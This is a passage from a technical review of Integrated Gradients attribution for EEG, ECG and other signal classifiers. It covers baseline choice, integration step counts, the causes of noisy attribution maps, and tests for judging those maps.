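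Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, tried both kinds of baseline on electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp) from 70 people with major depression and 70 healthy people. They cut the first five minutes of each recording into two-second windows of 19 channels by 400 samples, or 7,600 features, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. The average accuracy was 91% in five-fold cross-validation, which means training five networks and testing each on people left out of its training data.

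They computed IG with 100 steps on 4,000 correctly classified windows, using a baseline of zeros and a baseline of Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. They took the absolute values of the attributions, averaged them over time within each window and then over people, and ranked the 19 channels. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of channels in the same order, and the overlap of the top one, three and five channels. They describe the tau values as consistently high in all five folds, but show them only in a graph. It is also not entirely clear which baselines they compared, because in the results section they refer to "subject-specific local baselines" and zeros, not Gaussian noise.

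Agreement between channel rankings is little evidence of agreement at individual time points. For a linear model with normalised Gaussian data, a noise baseline with the same spread doubles the variance of every attribution, so half of the variation in each map is noise. But it also multiplies the average size of the attributions by about 1.4 in every channel, so the ranking stays the same. Šarčević and Frid examined attributions over time, found them comparatively unstable across folds and people, and based their analysis mainly on the averages.

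A third option is to use many real signals as baselines, compute a map for each, and average the maps. The attributions then sum to the model's output for the recording minus its average output for the baseline signals. In a linear model, this gives the same map as a single baseline equal to the average signal, but in other models it may not. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$, the input is 1 and the baselines are −1 and 1, then the average baseline is 0, and IG with that baseline gives 1. But the output is also 1 at both real baselines, so IG gives 0 for each, and the average is 0. Similarly, for a network that responds to a signal's power, the attributions reflect all the power in the recording when the baseline is a flat line, but only its difference from the typical power of real recordings when those are the baselines.

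Wang and colleagues used both approaches on functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) recordings from 169 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or neither. fNIRS uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain, and each recording had 22 channels and 600 time points. Their IG baseline was each channel's mean over the training set. They also used GradientSHAP, which draws random training recordings as baselines, takes the gradient at a random point on the path from each to the input, and adds a little noise. Both methods gave the highest average attribution to the same channel, over the orbitofrontal cortex. This agreement is reassuring, but it again concerns averages over time, and the two methods differ in more than the baseline.

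The effect of the baseline on single inputs is clearer in an image network. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, extend IG from input features to the individual routes information takes through a network. For one hidden unit of a digit classifier, they compared a black baseline with a grey one, a white one and the average image. The most important routes were largely the same, with an overlap generally above 0.8. On a few images, however, nearly all the attributions changed sign. The unit's activity on those images lay between its activity on the two baselines, so it rose along the path from one baseline and fell along the path from the other. The same can happen to any reading in a signal. If the model's output rises with the reading, a value of 0.5 gets a positive attribution with a baseline of 0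 and a negative one with a baseline of 1.

### A resting heartbeat as the baseline

*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* uses an ECG recorded at rest as the baseline, because no living heart produces a flat ECG and cardiologists judge a recording by how it differs from a normal one. In this study, 54 people wore a wireless ECG during seven activities, from sitting to running, for two minutes each. A network identified the activity from three leads, sampled 512 times per second, with 98.5% accuracy. With the sitting ECG as the baseline, the map for a walking ECG shows which parts of the recording distinguish walking from sitting.

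Using another recording as the baseline is difficult because two recordings rarely start at the same point in the heartbeat. For example, the input and the baseline might contain the same heartbeat, with its tall spike at sample 100 in the input and at sample 120 in the baseline. IG then compares the input's spike with a quiet stretch of the baseline at sample 100, and a quiet stretch of the input with the baseline's spike at sample 120. For a linear model with positive coefficients, the map shows a strong positive attribution at sample 100 and a strong negative one at sample 120, even though the heartbeats differ only in timing.

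To avoid this, the study shifts the baseline before computing the map. It estimates the length $P$ of one heartbeat from the average distance between the spikes in the baseline. For every shift $p$ from 0 to $P - 1$ samples, it multiplies the recording $t$ and the shifted baseline $b$ point by point, adds up the products, and keeps the shift for which the sum is largest in size:

$$s = \arg\max_{p} \left| \sum_k t_k\, b_{(k+p) \bmod P} \right|.$$

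At 60 beats per minute, this means trying 512 shifts, which takes very little computation because the network isn't involved.

Shifting the baseline can correct its starting point but not a difference in heart rate. If the heart beats once per second at rest and twice per second during a run, at most every second beat of the running ECG can line up with a beat of the baseline. Stretching the baseline in time might help, but the study only shifts it.

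The choice of baseline also affects which parts of the heartbeat can receive high attributions. The tall spikes received low attributions for almost all activities, which the study explains by noting that exercise changes them least. But when a spike in the recording lines up with a similar spike in the baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is small, and so is the attribution, however strongly the network responds to spikes. With a flat baseline, the same factor would be largest at the spikes. The study does not compare its maps numerically with those from a zero baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the finding is due to the baseline rather than the network.

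### Correcting for a poor baseline

Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, propose a method that they say needs no baseline. In fact it starts from an ordinary zero baseline and corrects the result with Shapley sampling, which estimates an electrode's average effect on the output over many random combinations of the other electrodes. Shapley sampling is slow, so they apply it to only a few example recordings. If $S_e(x_0)$ is the Shapley estimate for electrode $e$ in an example $x_0$, the corrected attribution in any other recording $x$ is

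$$C_e(x) = \mathrm{IG}_e(x) + \big[S_e(x_0) - \mathrm{IG}_e(x_0)\big].$$

This works if the correction in square brackets is the same for all recordings. The correction is the same if the network processes each electrode separately and adds up the results, so that $f(x) = \sum_e g_e(x_e)$, where $x_e$ is the whole time series from electrode $e$. The IG attributions of that electrode's time points then add up to $g_e(x_e) - g_e(x'_e)$. Changing the baseline changes only the second term, which doesn't depend on the recording.

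When a network combines electrodes, this no longer holds. The attribution of a single feature depends on the path, as in the example of the product $x_1 x_2$ in the previous section. Kawai and colleagues argue that the correction should still carry over because the integral of the gradients is the same along any path between two points, but that is true only of the total over all features.

They tested the method on three public EEG datasets, with 200 steps for IG and ten example recordings for the correction. They used Shapley sampling on all the recordings as the reference, and measured the rank correlation between its electrode scores and those of each method. The table gives one correlation per class, except for the five sleep stages, where it gives the range.

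| Task | Does the network combine electrodes? | Accuracy | IG with zero baseline | Compensated IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | No | 81.6% | 0.180 to 0.925 | 0.963 to 0.988 |
| Seizure / no seizure | No | 83.4% | 0.817 / 0.293 | 0.996 / 0.993 |
| Seizure / no seizure | Yes | 88.7% | 0.695 / −0.037 | 0.806 / 0.917 |
| Alcoholism / control | No | 69.5% | 0.260 / 0.258 | 0.994 / 0.995 |
| Alcoholism / control | Yes | 77.1% | 0.323 / 0.331 | 0.793 / 0.739 |

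The correction raised the correlation in every case, and the corrected scores came closest to the reference in networks that kept the electrodes separate. But the classification accuracy of those networks was 5 to 8 percentage points lower.

These correlations probably make the method look better than it is, because Shapley sampling is used for both the correction and the standard of comparison. A low correlation also doesn't prove that plain IG is wrong, because IG and the Shapley value can divide the output differently even with the same baseline, as they did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The study scored whole electrodes rather than time points, which is a more important limitation for anyone who wants a map over time.

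Integrated Gradients (IG) needs far fewer model evaluations than full Shapley sampling. For 200 recordings with 61 electrodes, Kawai and colleagues count 40,000 evaluations for IG, 650,000 for the compensated version and 12.2 million for Shapley sampling.

### From the integral to a sum

The remaining choice is how many points on the path to average over. Each point requires one gradient computation, which covers all the features, so a window with thousands of readings needs no more points than a single reading.

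Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into $m$ equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each. For $F = x^2$ with input 1 and baseline 0, the derivative at the point $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$, and the exact attribution is 1. The sum gives

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{2k}{m} = 1 + \frac{1}{m},$$

which is 1.25 with four steps and 1.02 with fifty. It is too large because the derivative rises along the path and the end of each step has the highest value. If we take the gradient in the middle of each step instead, the overestimate in one half of the step cancels the underestimate in the other, and four steps give exactly 1.

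*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of sums that use one end of each step. If $g(\alpha)$ is the derivative at the point $\alpha$, the error is at most about

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i |g'(\alpha_i)|\, (\alpha_{i+1} - \alpha_i)^2 .$$

For $x^2$ with four steps, this comes to $½ \times 4 \times 2 \times (¼)^2 = 0.25$, which equals the error above. With equal steps, doubling the number of steps halves the bound. The error is largest where the gradient changes fastest, so it makes sense to put more points there. The paper's method chooses the points that minimize the bound. The softmax can squeeze most of the change into a short stretch of the path, so probabilities tend to need more steps than logits.

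Smooth models allow better rules, such as Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced and weighted points. With $m$ points, it is exact if the gradient along the path is a polynomial of degree $2m - 1$ or less. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this property in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, where they built a network for graph data entirely out of polynomials. Its gradient has degree 15 at most, so eight points are enough to compute the integral to the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

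Most signal networks use ReLU, so their gradients jump where a ReLU switches on or off. The midpoint rule can misplace a jump by up to half a step, so doubling the number of steps only halves the largest possible error. The midpoint rule is still a sensible default, since it needs no more gradient evaluations than taking the end of each step.

### The completeness check and its blind spot

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the attributions and comparing the sum with $f(x) - f(x')$. By completeness, a gap means there are too few steps. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum to within 5% of this difference, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was so nonlinear.

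The check is easy to run and catches many errors, but it tests only the total. For example, for $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with four steps, using the gradient at the end of each, gives 1.25 and −1.25. These sum to 0, which is exactly the change in output, so the check passes even though each attribution is 25% too large in magnitude.

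Adding up the attributions is the same as integrating the slope of the output along the path. Feng and colleagues prove that the gap in the completeness check equals the numerical error of that one integral. The errors of individual features can be much larger, because errors with opposite signs cancel in the sum. This is especially a concern for jagged maps of signals, where positive and negative attributions alternate thousands of times.

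Liu and colleagues show that this also happens in a trained network. With eight steps, the gap in their digit classifier was already below 1% of the change in output, but on 179 images every route through the hidden unit they were studying got an attribution of exactly zero. With 16 steps, this still happened on 38 images. They therefore checked the rankings against a computation with 512 steps. With 64 steps, the overlap of the top-ranked routes exceeded 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

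The percentage gap can also overstate the error. If the output for the recording is almost the same as for the baseline, a tiny absolute error becomes a large percentage of the difference. Dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute attributions is then more informative.

### How many steps are enough

The number of steps varies between studies. Šarčević and Frid chose 100 for their EEG windows as a compromise between accuracy and computing time, and Kawai and colleagues used 200. Feng and colleagues used 50 when they compared IG with other methods on graph data.

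A number of steps that suits one model may be too low for another. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on four families of language models and judged them by the completeness gap. Three families needed about 500 steps, and the study settled on 1,000 for the fourth, Qwen. Within one model, some inputs also need more steps than others. *XU-RS* (2026), also on language models, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

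Because of the blind spot, it is better to look at the map itself. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) did this for AlexNet, an image classifier, by measuring the average difference between a map computed with 300 steps and maps computed with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 steps. It found 128 steps sufficient.

The same idea works without a fixed reference. Compute the map $A^{(m)}$ with $m$ steps, say 32, and again with twice as many, and measure the relative change

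$$R = \frac{\sum_i |A_i^{(2m)} - A_i^{(m)}|}{\sum_i |A_i^{(2m)}|}.$$

Doubling can stop once $R$ falls below a small threshold, such as 1%. The sum runs over individual time points and channels, before any averaging, and absolute values prevent the errors from cancelling. If only the ranking matters, the overlap of the top-ranked time points can replace $R$. If the gradient is evaluated at the end of each step, each round can reuse the previous round's gradients for half of its points.

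For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, with the gradient taken at the end of each step, going from four steps to eight changes the attributions from ±1.25 to ±1.125. This is a change of 11%, so the procedure continues, although the completeness check was satisfied from the start. $R$ first drops below 1% in the comparison of 64 steps with 128, when the remaining error is about 0.8%. With the midpoint rule, the map is exact from the start, so the first comparison shows no change.

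Doubling can stop too early if the output changes only in a very short stretch of the path. Suppose a probability jumps from 0 to 1 between $\alpha = 0.51$ and $\alpha = 0.52$. Neither eight nor 16 evenly spaced steps have a point in that stretch, so both maps are close to zero and seem to agree. The completeness check catches this error because the attributions sum to about 0 while the output has risen by 1. The safest rule is to double the steps until the map stops changing and the sum also matches the change in output. One can find the number of steps needed for each of a few dozen varied recordings, then use the largest for the rest.

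## Where the noise comes from

Using too few steps can make a map look noisy. This cause is the easiest to rule out, by doubling the number of steps and checking whether the map changes. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, applied IG to a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. The normalised gap in the completeness check fell from 0.052 with 10 steps to 0.011 with 50. Any noise that remains once more steps no longer change the map comes from the model's gradients, the path, or the multiplication by the difference from the baseline.

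### Shattered gradients

In a deep network, the gradients at two inputs can be almost unrelated, even if the inputs are fairly close. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues showed this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), using untrained networks with one input and 200 ReLU units per layer. They computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope varied gradually, like a random walk, because each unit that switched on or off changed it only slightly. With 24 layers, the slope resembled white noise.

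A network's gradient is a sum over all routes from input to output, and a route counts only if every unit on it is active. A typical input activates half the units in each layer, and a second typical input activates only half of those. After $L$ layers, the two inputs share a fraction $1/2^L$ of their active routes, which is also the correlation between their gradients. For ten layers, it is about 0.001. In networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the correlation between gradients falls much more slowly with depth. With suitable rescaling, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 even at 100 layers.

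This theory describes untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) found that depth had little effect on how fine-grained the gradients of their trained image networks were, so it is unclear how much of the noise in a trained network comes from depth. But Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, suggest that shattering explains the scattered pixels in IG maps of a 121-layer network. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, still treat shattering as the problem to solve and attribute it to the network's non-linear parts.

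Gradients also exaggerate small, fast fluctuations of the output. The slope of a small wave in the output is proportional to the wave's height times its frequency. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) therefore describes the gradient as a high-pass filter, and averaging over altered inputs as a low-pass filter.

IG averages too, but only along one line. Consider the model

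$$f = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01 \sin\big(1000\,(x_1 - x_2)\big).$$

The last term never moves the output by more than 0.01. With a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), the two readings stay equal all along the path, so the derivative of the last term is always 10 for $x_1$ and −10 for $x_2$. The IG map is (11, −9), the same as for the linear model with a steep slope term in the section on axioms. If the ripple were $0.01 \sin(1000\,x_1)$ instead, the path would cross about 160 of its cycles, which would add less than 0.01 to the attribution of $x_1$. Averaging removes ripples that the path crosses, but not ripples parallel to the path. Using more integration steps doesn't help, because the integral is already exact.

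Trained networks seem to behave in a similar way. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) found that an image network's gradient was about ten times as large as the slope of the output along the path, so most of the gradient pointed in other directions. The gradients at different points on the path were also correlated, so they did not cancel in the average. This correlation is evidence against the assumption in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) that the noise is uncorrelated between points on the path.

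Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the average spatial frequency of attribution maps for 1,000 images, where a higher value means finer detail. For a plain ReLU network, it was 0.390 for the gradient at the input, 0.396 for IG and 0.286 for SmoothGrad. For ResNet50, it was 0.263 for the gradient and 0.253 for IG. Averaging along the path therefore made almost no difference in either network, although multiplying by the image may have restored some fine detail that the averaging removed.

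Shattered gradients are a likely cause when slight noise in the recording changes the attribution map a lot but hardly changes the model's output. One can check this by comparing the gradients between neighbouring points on the path, and between each point and slightly noisy copies of it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Training determines how a network behaves on realistic inputs, but most of the path may consist of unrealistic ones. With a flat baseline, the path starts with copies of the input at a few percent of its real amplitude. A real recording as the baseline can cause the same problem. If its heartbeats are out of step with those of the input, the midpoint of the path has two half-height spikes per beat, which no healthy heart produces.

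Niwarthana and colleagues compared the straight path with one that passes through the genotypes of real people in the training data. The straight path accumulated 3.4 times as much negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable its points are. Its gradients were 2.5 times as large on average, and their variance from step to step was 9.7 times as high. The two paths also gave different attribution maps, with a rank correlation of 0.41 and 38% overlap among the top 100 variants.

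Unrealistic inputs may also reduce the agreement between maps from networks trained with different seeds, because these networks can behave differently where there are no training data. In the same study, the correlation between maps from retrained networks was 0.52 for IG and 0.83 for a method that uses paths through real genotypes. But that method also averages over several paths, which probably also raises the correlation.

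The scaled-down inputs along the Integrated Gradients path may cause less noise for signals than for genotypes. A person has zero, one or two copies of a genetic variant, so the model is never trained on values in between. A badly placed electrode can produce a faint ECG, however, and some networks rescale every recording before processing it.

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) similarly argues that a straight line between two images leaves the region where realistic images lie. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that the straight path adds an image's coarse structure and fine detail at the same rate. They suspect that fine detail early in the path triggers erratic gradients. With a flat baseline, a heartbeat recording at 5% amplitude likewise has the same ratio of sensor noise to heartbeat as the full recording.

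One sign of this problem is a map that changes considerably with the path or the baseline. The evidence is stronger if the gradients also fluctuate most where the path is farthest from any training recording. It is easy to compute the distance from each point on the path to its nearest training recording and compare it with the usual distance between real recordings.

### Flat stretches of the path

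IG also collects gradients where the output has levelled off. With a single feature this is harmless, because the slope there is zero. With several features, the output can stay flat because large effects cancel, as in

$$f = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 0.4) + 10\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

With a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), the output reaches 0.4 after a fifth of the path and then stays there. The attributions up to that point are (2.2, −1.8). The remaining four fifths of the path add (8, −8), which sums to zero but makes up most of the full map, (10.2, −9.8).

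Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found the same pattern in three image networks. For each of 2,500 photographs, they split the path at the point where the output had completed 90% of its rise, and computed a map for each part. In Inception-v3, this point came after 28% of the path on average. The attributions from the second part summed to only 10% of the total, but their overall magnitude was 2.5 times that of those from the first part. For ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.7.

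The full Inception-v3 map therefore resembled the map of the flat stretch (cosine similarity 0.88) more than the map of the rise (0.63). The map of the flat stretch was also worse on both of the study's quality measures, sensitivity to noise and faithfulness. Slight noise changed it by 67% of its own size, compared with 53% for the map of the rise. Miglani and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the effects of removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels, which was 0.16 for the flat stretch and 0.28 for the rise.

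*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also describes the gradients from flat stretches as low quality. In one of its examples, the gradient taken 2% of the way along the path looks like a good explanation of the prediction on its own.

Researchers disagree on which part of the path is noisy. Miglani and colleagues found the noise near the input, after the output had levelled off, while *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* places it mainly near the baseline. Myana and colleagues describe flat stretches at both ends, where the gradients are noisier. The answer probably depends on the network and the baseline, so it is best to check the path in question. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along it. Adding up the absolute attributions from each stretch also shows how much of the map accumulates while the output barely changes.

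A large contribution from a flat stretch can still be meaningful. In the example above, the values 8 and −8 reflect a real dependence on the difference between the two readings. If $x_1$ alone rises by 0.1, the output rises by 1.

### Opposite weights on neighbouring samples

At 512 samples per second, neighbouring ECG readings are 2 milliseconds apart and usually almost equal, so the data barely determine how a network divides its weight between them. Suppose two readings are close to 1 and typically differ by 0.01. Weights of (1, 1) give an output of about 2, and changing them to (11, −9) changes the output by only about 0.1.

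A linear model fitted by gradient descent shows how such weights persist. If both readings have a variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the error in the sum of the two weights shrinks at a rate proportional to $1 + \rho$, and the error in their difference at a rate proportional to $1 - \rho$. For $\rho = 0.999$, the error in the difference shrinks about 2,000 times more slowly. Much of the random initial difference between the weights can therefore remain after training, and it varies with the seed.

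Training for longer doesn't necessarily help. At the best fit, noise in the training data causes a random error in the difference between the two weights that is about 45 times as large as the error in their sum. Redundant samples can therefore make maps jagged and lower seed agreement. A penalty on the sum of squared weights counteracts this by favoring (1, 1), whose squares sum to 2, over (11, −9), whose squares sum to 202.

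IG passes such weights straight into the map. For a one-layer model $f(x) = H\big(\sum_j w_j x_j\big)$ with a smooth function $H$, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give the formula

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \big[f(x) - f(x')\big]\, \frac{w_i (x_i - x'_i)}{\sum_j w_j (x_j - x'_j)} .$$

The weights and the differences from the baseline determine the shape of the map, and $H$ affects only its total. With weights (11, −9), a zero baseline and equal readings, the attributions are always 5.5 and −4.5 times the change in output. Large weights can also make the map less stable. Bhusal and colleagues bound how much the map can change when the input changes slightly, and one term of the bound grows with the sum of squared weights.

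The typical sign of redundant samples is an attribution map whose neighbouring values have opposite signs and nearly cancel when added. To confirm this, one can raise two neighbouring readings together and then move them in opposite directions. If only the opposite movement strongly changes the output, the model has large opposite weights on them. Comparing networks retrained from different seeds helps show whether the pattern is useful or accidental. A slope detector that the task requires should reappear with every seed, but a leftover from the random initialization should not.

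### Gaps at zero crossings

Multiplying by the difference from the baseline can also make a map uneven, even for a very regular model. Take an energy detector, which adds up the squares of all the samples:

$$F(x) = \sum_t x_t^2 .$$

The model $f(x) = \sum_t x_t^2$ treats every instant in the same way. With a zero baseline, its derivative for sample $t$ is $2\alpha x_t$ at the point $\alpha$ of the path. The average of this derivative over the path is $x_t$, and multiplying it by the input $x_t$ gives an attribution of $x_t^2$. For the input (1, 0, −1, 0), which is one coarsely sampled cycle of a wave, the map is (1, 0, 1, 0), which makes the model seem to ignore every other instant.

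Any oscillation produces gaps in the map. For a sine wave, the map is a squared sine, which falls to zero twice per cycle. A steady brain wave of 10 cycles per second therefore gives a map with a gap every 50 milliseconds, although the strength of the wave never changes.

Changing the baseline only moves the gaps. With a baseline of 1 at every instant, each sample's attribution is $x_t^2 - 1$, and the map for the same input is (0, −1, 0, −1). Omitting the multiplication doesn't remove the gaps either, because the average gradient of this model is $x_t$, which is also zero at the crossings.

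Shifting the recording by a quarter of a cycle helps identify this effect. The input becomes (0, 1, 0, −1) and the map becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), while the output is still 2. If the gaps in the map move with the wave and the output stays the same, the gaps come from the signal's phase and not from the model being more sensitive to certain instants.

### Artefact or true irregularity

Of these causes, only numerical error makes the map differ from the exact IG values, and adding integration steps removes it without any loss. Noise from the other causes is part of the exact values, and whether smoothing it does harm depends on what the model does.

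Smoothing does almost no harm for the energy detector. Averaging neighbouring values turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into ½ everywhere, which keeps the total and reflects that the model treats the four instants equally. For the linear model $11x_1 - 9x_2$, the same averaging turns the attributions (11, −9) into (1, 1), which hides that the two inputs push the output in opposite directions.

The rippled model in the section on shattered gradients has the same map as the linear model, (11, −9), but for the rippled model the smoothed map is a better guide to the effect of any noticeable change in the input. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the linear model's output rises by 1.1 and the rippled model's by only 0.095. Running the models on an altered input can therefore reveal a difference that the unsmoothed map does not show.

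Max-pooling is a common operation that keeps only the largest value in each small group. For the model $\max(x_1, x_2) + \max(x_3, x_4)$ with a zero baseline and the rising signal (1, 2, 3, 4), IG gives (0, 2, 0, 4), which looks like a comb. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that max-pooling puts similar checkerboard patterns into the gradients of image networks. The patterns also appeared in an untrained network, so training cannot be their only source.

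To support calling these patterns artefacts, they used gradients to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. Gradients without their fine detail predicted almost as well as the full ones, and much better than shuffled or random gradients. However, the result depends on the kind of change. If the change varies smoothly from pixel to pixel, the gradient's fine detail averages out of the prediction, even if the network does respond to such detail.

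Mehrpanah and colleagues argue instead that grainy gradients reflect how sharply the network itself responds. They trained networks that differed only in how smooth their version of ReLU was. The smoother version reduced the average spatial frequency of the plain gradient from 0.390 to 0.202, with no change to the attribution method. SmoothGrad then changed this frequency by only 0.005, compared with 0.104 for the ordinary network. They call this change the explanation gap and treat it as a sign of lost faithfulness. But the measure counts all removed detail as a loss, including ripples too small to matter.

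Both groups worked with images, and they could be right about different parts of the noise. The checks below help find the cause in a given signal network.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The map changes when the number of steps doubles | Too few steps | Keep doubling until the map settles |
| Slight noise in the input changes the map but not the output | Shattered gradients | Compare gradients at neighbouring points and noisy copies |
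| The map depends strongly on the baseline or route | Inputs unlike the training data | Measure the distance from the path to the nearest training recordings |
| Most of the map accumulates while the output barely moves | Flat stretches | Plot the output and gradient size along the path |
| Neighbouring attributions are large, opposite and nearly cancel | Redundant samples | Move neighbouring readings together, then in opposite directions |
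| Attribution vanishes wherever the signal meets the baseline | Multiplication by the difference | Shift the signal by a quarter cycle and see whether the gaps move |
| The map has a comb pattern with fixed spacing | Max-pooling or skipped samples | Look for the same spacing in an untrained copy of the network |

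## How to test an attribution map

The checks above help us find out why a map is noisy. To judge the map itself, or whether smoothing improved it, we need scores that apply to any map. Each of the usual tests measures only one property, and several can give a useless map a perfect score.

### Measuring jaggedness

The simplest measure compares each attribution with the next one in time. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, average the absolute differences between neighbouring time points. Without the averaging, their sum is the total variation of the map. Both numbers shrink if every attribution shrinks, so maps of different sizes need a relative version:

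$$J = \frac{\sum_t |A_{t+1} - A_t|}{\sum_t |A_t|}.$$

If the signal has several channels, both sums also run over them. $J$ is 0 for a constant map and close to 2 for a map that alternates between +1 and −1.

A single spike also scores 2, although it may be the right map for a network that detects one faulty reading. Counting sign changes distinguishes the spike, which has none, from the alternating map, which changes sign at every step. Neither number measures whether the map is correct, since a jagged map such as (11, −9) can be exactly right.

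### Stability under noise and retraining

To measure input stability, one can make 20 or more copies of the recording, add random noise about as large as the sensor's own noise to each, and compute their maps. The stability score is the average Spearman rank correlation between each of these maps and the original map. The correlation is 1 if two maps put all the time points in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Ranks don't depend on the size of the attributions, so producing smaller numbers, as SmoothGrad may have done on ResNet101, doesn't improve a method's score.

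The test should also record how much the model's output changes, because if the noise changes the prediction, the map should change too. Rank correlation can be misleadingly low when most attributions are close to zero, because slight noise shuffles their order even if the peaks stay in place. The overlap of the top 5% of time points is a useful second measure.

Seed agreement is the average correlation between the maps from networks retrained with different random seeds. Ten networks, as in the ECG study by Arends and colleagues, give 45 pairs of maps for each recording. The networks should perform about equally well, or the maps may differ just because some networks are worse.

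Smoothing raises these correlations almost automatically. If two maps share a slowly varying part and each has independent noise of the same variance, their correlation is 0.5. Averaging over nine neighbouring points cuts the noise variance to a ninth and raises the correlation to 0.9. This is an improvement if the slow part is what matters, but the maps already shared that part before smoothing. Arends and colleagues smoothed their maps with a filter 31 samples (62 milliseconds) wide before comparing attribution methods, so their correlations are probably higher than those between the raw maps.

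Smoothing makes unrelated maps more likely to agree by chance. The correlation between two unrelated noise maps with 5,000 points typically differs from zero by about 0.014. If we average each map in blocks of 50, only 100 values remain, and the typical difference rises to 0.1.

A correlation therefore needs a reference level. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a study of image classifiers, uses the agreement between the maps of two different images of the same class. The same reference works for signals. If heartbeats are aligned in time, the maps of two different patients may already correlate strongly, and only the agreement above that level is specific to the individual recording.

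### Deletion and insertion

Unlike measures of stability and jaggedness, the deletion test accounts for how time points affect the model's output. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) applies it to electrical signals by replacing samples with a baseline value, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and plotting the class probability against the fraction replaced. The score is the area under this curve, where lower is better. The area is 0.05 if the probability falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 10% of the samples, and 0.5 if it falls steadily over the whole signal.

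Insertion reverses deletion by starting from the baseline signal and restoring the highest-ranked samples first, so a larger area under the curve is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, and also optimises maps for that score. A high score is weaker evidence that a map is faithful if the map was optimised for it.

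Deleting samples in random order shows how much of the effect comes from damaging the signal, regardless of which samples are deleted. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) did this for 30 time series, and its attributions beat random order on all five seeds. But in the deletion test, the advantage varied between series by about as much as its average size, so a good average is weak evidence that the map for any one series is good.

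The value that replaces a deleted reading can determine the result of a deletion test. Common choices are zero, the channel's mean, random noise and interpolation between neighbouring samples. Deletion to zero favors IG with a zero baseline, because when a model's output is a sum of separate effects, one per reading, setting a reading to zero changes the output by exactly its IG attribution. This test also cannot assess readings that are already zero.

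Arends and colleagues used interpolation instead. They replaced the top-ranked samples, 1% at a time, until they had replaced 30% of the heartbeat, and added a little noise to the interpolated values. This keeps the signal more realistic, but it probably favors smooth maps. In the bump (0, 1, 2, 1, 0), interpolating only the second and fourth values gives 1 and 1 again, so nothing changes, but interpolating the three middle values together removes the whole bump. The top samples in a jagged map tend to be scattered, so interpolation restores them, while those in a smoothed map form a continuous stretch. Setting samples to zero can have the opposite bias, because scattered zeros create sharp jumps that may never have appeared in the network's training data.

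The study of electrical signals always deletes blocks of the same length, to avoid favoring any method's resolution. This matters when comparing a map before and after smoothing. But block deletion cannot reveal detail finer than a block, so it is best to delete single samples as well.

Deleting an important part of a signal can have little effect if the signal repeats the same information elsewhere. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studies networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Removing the left ventricle from two annotated frames had no more effect than removing a control region, but removing it from every frame had a larger effect than the control. Similarly, deleting one beat from a ten-beat ECG may have little effect if the network can use the other nine.

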